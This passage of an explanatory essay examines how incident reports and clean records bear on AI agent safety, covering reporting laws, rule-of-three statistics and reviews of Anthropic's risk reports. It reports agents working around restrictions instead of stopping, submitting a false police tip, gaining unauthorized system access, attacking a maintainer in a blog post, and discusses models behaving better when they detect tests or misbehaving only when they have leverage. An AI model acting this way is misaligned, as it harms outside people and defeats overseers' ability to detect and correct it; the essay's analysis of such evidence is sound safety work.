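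Whether her losses would qualify is debatable. Lawyers could argue about whether files are property, and losing a home directory that has a recent backup is hardly serious harm. Permanently losing a small company's only customer records might be. The email is harder to classify, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Read literally, the definition could include a single email that sent one client's medical details to another. Regulators are unlikely to want the model's developer to report every such email.

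Data protection regulators already receive reports of misdirected emails from the organizations that send them. Under European and British law, an organization that loses or wrongly discloses personal data must usually tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Britain's regulator recorded 4,604 data security incidents between July and September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Of these, 1,371 were cyber incidents, and the rest included emails sent to the wrong recipient.

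| Law | Who reports | A wiped home directory | A wrongly sent email |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models | Only if the loss is serious, and even then arguable | Possible on a literal reading, unlikely in practice |
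| EU and UK data protection law | The organization responsible for the data | Yes, if it held other people's data and the loss puts them at risk | Yes, if it disclosed personal data and puts someone at risk |

The law most likely to require a report of Ruth's mistake therefore has nothing to do with AI. Ruth or her client would have to report it, not the company that made the agent, and the regulator wouldn't necessarily learn that an agent had sent the message. Adding a question to the form about whether an AI system took the action without a person's approval would be an easy way to find out how many of these breaches involve agents, though it would still miss those that nobody noticed or reported.

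### When a stranger notices first

The deadlines in the AI laws start when a developer learns of an incident, so they don't help when the developer misses one. Anthropic had this problem in the summer of 2026.

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that during testing or internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

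In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The police therefore had the tip long before Anthropic knew it existed, but they apparently didn't recognize what it was, because it ended up marked as spam. Anthropic had records that could explain the tip but hadn't found the problem in them. The system worked only in that nobody seems to have acted on false evidence about a murder.

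Ruth monitors her agent through an evening summary, without the staff and software Anthropic has for watching its models. If the agent sends a client something false or insulting, the client will see it first and may assume that Ruth wrote it. The Observatory's highest-scoring incident also came to light through its target. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published a blog post attacking him, and he wrote about it. The agent's owner came forward only later and shared its instructions, which didn't call for such an attack.

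Most recipients are less able to investigate. A restaurant with a double booking has no reason to suspect an agent, and if it did, it wouldn't know which company to tell. Reports from third parties would be easier to collect if agents' messages and bookings were labeled as coming from an agent and gave an address for complaints. An agent could leave out the label, so the program that sends the message should add it, not the model.

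### What a useful report contains

A few more facts could make a user's report far more useful. Many of the posts that the Observatory screened out lacked something its model needed to judge them. Reports can still be short, and a form with 50 questions would mostly discourage people from filling it in. Here is how Ruth might report a forged invoice (the details are invented).

| Field | Ruth's report |
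|---|---|
| What the agent did, and when | Paid a forged invoice for $1,850 on 3 November |
| Who noticed, and when | The real supplier, on 24 November |
| Agent, model and version | Copied from the settings page, with the date of the last update |
| What it was allowed to do | Read email and make payments from a card without approval |
| What it had been told | "Pay invoices from my regular suppliers", an instruction from March |
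| Evidence | The forged email, the agent's log for that payment and the bank record |
| Harm, and to whom | Ruth lost $1,850 and the supplier got its money three weeks late |
| What could be undone | The bank recovered nothing |
| Amount of use | About 60 payments a month for eight months |
| Where else it was reported | The bank's fraud team, with a case number |

Permissions, versions and logs matter for the same reasons as in any single case. It is less obvious why a report should record who noticed the incident, and most posts don't. If outsiders discovered half of the forged payments in a collection of reports, and did so weeks late, users' own reports are probably missing many more. The time between an incident and its discovery also shows how long a harm can stay hidden, which helps users decide how far back to check.

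The form's entry for amount of use can show whether failures tend to come in the first week or after months of smooth operation, when a user has stopped checking. It can't give a failure rate, because only people who have paid a forgery fill in the form. Ruth's one forgery in about 480 payments therefore doesn't show how common such failures are.

A case number lets whoever runs the collection recognize duplicates. The Observatory had to infer from the wording of posts which of its 895 reports described the same event, and it acknowledges that it may have merged some separate incidents and counted others twice. With Ruth's permission, a case number could also link her report to the bank's, which would confirm that the payment took place.

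Ruth should keep what she saw separate from what she thinks caused it. "The agent went rogue" and "the agent hallucinated the supplier" are both theories. A reader with the log can test either one, but can't recover the facts from a report that contains only the theory. She should also include near misses, such as a payment on a forged invoice that the agent prepared and the bank blocked. Near misses are easier to admit to, and the United crew's incident in 1974 was one.

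## Rare and severe harms: what a clean record shows

Incident reports cover only failures, but many heavy delegators have used agents for a long time without anything terrible happening. The harms that would hurt Ruth most, such as an agent leaking every client's contracts, are rare enough that most people like her will never see one, even if the risk is unacceptably high. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when it contains more independent chances for harm, and it usually contains fewer than it seems to.

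### The rule of three

Suppose 1,000 people delegate heavily for a year and none of them suffers a severe loss. Let p be the chance that any one person suffers such a loss in a year. If one person's luck doesn't depend on another's, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

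Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 1,000 people use an agent for a year and none has a severe loss, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 severe losses per 1,000 person-years. Among 10 million users, roughly the number Meta says have set up Muse, that rate would mean 30,000 severe losses a year.

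The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't show that. At one loss per 1,000 person-years, 37% of groups this size would have a clean year. To show that the rate is at most one per 100,000 person-years, researchers would need 300,000 clean person-years. A single loss would raise the upper limit on the rate only from 3 to about 4.7 per 1,000.

Ruth's year without a severe loss is one person-year of data. By the same rule, it excludes only rates above about three severe losses a year, and she presumably expected a lower rate already.

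These limits assume that the group still includes everyone who started and that any loss would have been noticed. If only a share s of losses is noticed, the limit for n people becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). For example, if 1,000 people would notice only one in ten severe losses and report none in a year, the annual rate could still be as high as 30 per 1,000 people.

### Why 365,000 days are not 365,000 trials

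A company could make the same record look much better by counting days instead of people. A thousand people add up to 365,000 person-days in a year, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8 bad days per million.

That calculation assumes each day is an independent test, but Ruth's agent has the same permissions every day and still follows the instruction she gave it in March. If her setup is dangerous, it is probably dangerous all year, and one more quiet day adds little evidence if it is safe.

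Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one day says nothing about the same person's other days, and 1 if all of a person's days turn out alike. When each person contributes m days, the correlation multiplies the variance of the average by a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 365 days per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 364 × 0.1, or 37.4. The 365,000 days then provide about as much information as 9,800 independent days, which raises the limit to about 3 bad days per 10,000.

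| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent days | Limit on bad days, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 365,000 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 79,000 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 37.4 | 9,800 | 307 |
| 1 | 365 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A clean record can't show which row is right, because measuring how bad days cluster requires a record with some bad days in it. A correlation of 0.1 means that a person who has had one bad day has about a 10% chance of another on any other day. That seems too high for wiped hard drives, because most users would notice the first one and try to prevent another. It is more plausible for harm that users don't notice, such as an agent repeatedly copying clients' files into a folder anyone can open.

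Three bad days per 10,000 is about 11 per 100 person-years. This is higher than the earlier limit of 3 per 1,000 because it counts bad days, while the earlier limit counts people harmed. With a correlation of 0.1, someone who has one bad day can expect about 36 more that year. If 3 of the 1,000 people had 37 bad days each, that would make about 110 bad days in 365,000, or 3 per 10,000. The limit on the number of people harmed stays at 3 per 1,000.

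Researchers who want a tighter limit should therefore add people before they add days. They still need enough days for slow problems to appear.

### Failures shared by every user

Adding more people helps only if their agents don't all fail together. Everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, confused users' home directories with temporary folders. A faulty update could affect all of a model's users at once, and so could a scam email that works on every copy of the model.

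Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a shared failure that severely harms 5% of users. The average rate is then 5 severe losses per 1,000 person-years, which is above the limit that a clean year among 1,000 people is supposed to establish. At that rate, the chance of a clean year would be less than 1% if the losses were independent, but it is 90% because they happen together.

With 10 million users, the chance of a clean year would still be 90%, and in a bad year 500,000 of them would be harmed. Putting an upper limit of 10% on the yearly chance of a shared failure requires about 29 clean years, because each year, rather than each user, is an independent trial.

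Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The same partner had built all four tests, and the incidents had a shared cause. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Dividing four by the number of tests would give a poor estimate of the risk elsewhere, because the incidents depended so heavily on one partner's setup.

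### Searching and finding nothing

The same incidents show how much a clean record depends on the search behind it. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

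Dividing 3 by 481 million gives a limit of about 6 serious incidents per billion transcripts, but only if the search would have caught every one. The search found all four known incidents. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so this barely rules out a miss rate of one half. The four may also be easier to find than most, since earlier searches had already found them.

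Planting fake incidents among the transcripts would be a better check. If the search found all 30 of 30, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 10%, at least for incidents like the planted ones.

### The miles a self-driving car would need

Engineers faced this problem with self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

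That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. The table shows the miles needed for three goals, all with 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

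The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive enough miles to meet the last goal for deaths. If self-driving cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it. Small improvements in rare harms are therefore the hardest to demonstrate.

The formula behind the last row also works for Ruth's payments:

n = agent's rate × (2.49 ÷ difference between the rates)²

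In the earlier example, people paid a forged invoice once in 4,000 payments and agents once in 5,000, which is also a 20% improvement. Showing the difference would take about 495,000 payments, or a year's payments from 680 people like Ruth. That is feasible if somebody checks every payment. If both rates were a thousand times lower, it would take a year's payments from 680,000 people.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular dangerous scenarios, accelerated testing and limited pilot studies. Testers could similarly expose agents to rare situations many times on purpose. Ruth may receive a few forged invoices a year, but a tester can give a copy of her agent 3,000 in an afternoon. If it pays none, the upper limit on its failure rate is about one in 1,000 forgeries, but only for the kinds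 of forgery the tester thought of.

Later work has also asked how much clean driving adds to the confidence people already had in a car's safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher explains that he and his colleagues took this approach when they revisited the problem. He considers it more realistic because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first.

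As a simplified example, suppose simulations and design reviews lead engineers to put a 90% probability on a car's death rate being 0.5 per 100 million miles and 10% on it being 3. The chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is 61% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 10% to about 1%. Without the simulations and reviews, the same miles would only put the upper limit at 3 per 100 million.

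The answer is reliable only if the 90% confidence is justified. For agents, the best source of such confidence is a restriction that works whatever the model does. If Ruth's bank refuses to pay any account she hasn't approved, then even before her agent pays its first bill, she has good reason to expect few forged payments.

### How long a record lasts

All these calculations assume that next year will resemble last year. The researcher on the mailing list defends them as a best case. A claim that fails even under that assumption was certainly too optimistic.

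If the company behind Ruth's agent replaces the model every two months, a thousand users provide only 167 person-years of evidence about each model, and the limit after two clean months is 18 per 1,000 person-years instead of 3. Evidence from older models is still useful, but it is hard to say how useful. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues partly from experience with earlier models that its newer ones are unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned, that is, to pursue seriously unintended aims across a wide range of situations. The report also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

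A record can also become outdated when the model stays the same but its permissions change. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Few ordinary users would give a model this task, but the result shows why a clean record with safeguards on is poor evidence about the same model with them off. Similarly, if Ruth raises her agent's payment limit from $500 to $50,000, her record covers only payments of up to $500, not the larger ones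 that could now ruin her.

Attackers can end an agent's good record even if the agent doesn't change. Once a swindler finds a forged invoice that works, he can send it to everyone who uses that model. The earlier months without incident are little help in predicting how many of them will pay.

For the largest risks, a clean record may be useful evidence for only a very short time. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on that risk even over months.

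### When a model has little to gain

A perfect record might provide no evidence about one kind of failure. A misaligned model that can detect when misbehavior is worth the risk of being caught and retrained could behave well wherever misbehavior would gain it little, which probably includes handling Ruth's calendar and electricity bill. It might misbehave only if it had, say, control over the code used to train its successor.

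A clean record favors one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. A well-aligned model would pay Ruth's bills correctly, and so would this misaligned one. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the model was misaligned in this way should still think so after a clean year, whether it had a thousand users or ten million.

In its report, Anthropic deals separately with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and is less confident about ruling it out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in his critique of the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that this distinction is very reassuring, because the misalignment could appear only when the model has the leverage to gain a lot. He seems right that this is the case to worry about, and consumer use contains few situations like that.

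Still, the argument holds only if the model almost never misjudges its situation. Ten million people like Ruth would give their agents 300 million tasks a day. If the model wrongly decided once in a million tasks that misbehavior was worthwhile, it would misbehave 300 times a day. Heavy delegators also give it some incentive to misbehave, since their agents hold passwords and payment cards. Users would notice some of these incidents, though they might well mistake them for ordinary errors.

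A large clean record is much stronger evidence against a model that misbehaves indiscriminately. Suppose such a model did something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A thousand people like Ruth delegate about 11 million tasks a year, so it would commit about 1,100 harmful acts. Even if users noticed only one in a hundred, they would see about eleven.

Ordinary use also has the advantage of not being staged. Models can sometimes recognize a test and may behave better during it. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would probably misbehave somewhere among millions of real errands, provided the errands were varied. Ten million requests for the same restaurant booking would reveal little about what the model does with a contract or a password.

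### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people using it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe resulting from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

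That is a reasonable use of a clean record, because METR combined it with other evidence. METR also needed the extra support, because the model might have recognized some of the alignment tests, which would make its good results less informative. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's tests had also missed some minor misaligned behavior, so METR suspected there was more.

By August 2026, Anthropic's assurances had become slightly weaker. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from models deployed in the summer of 2025 as very low. The August 2026 report covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. According to Mowshowitz, the report's arguments again supported "very low", but Anthropic settled on "low" because it was less certain. The rating concerns catastrophic harm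 from misalignment and excludes honest mistakes, such as an agent accidentally deleting a user's files.

METR published its review of this rating on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

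They were much more critical of the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. As with any unreliable search, a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods might have produced it when the risk was higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

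Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no independent record to check the report against. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions before publication. Anthropic's own assessment of the nine Mythos 5 runs came out three days later.

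If the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, the rating will need new evidence each time a more capable model comes out. Ruth's agent may switch to that model overnight and keep all the permissions she gave the old one.
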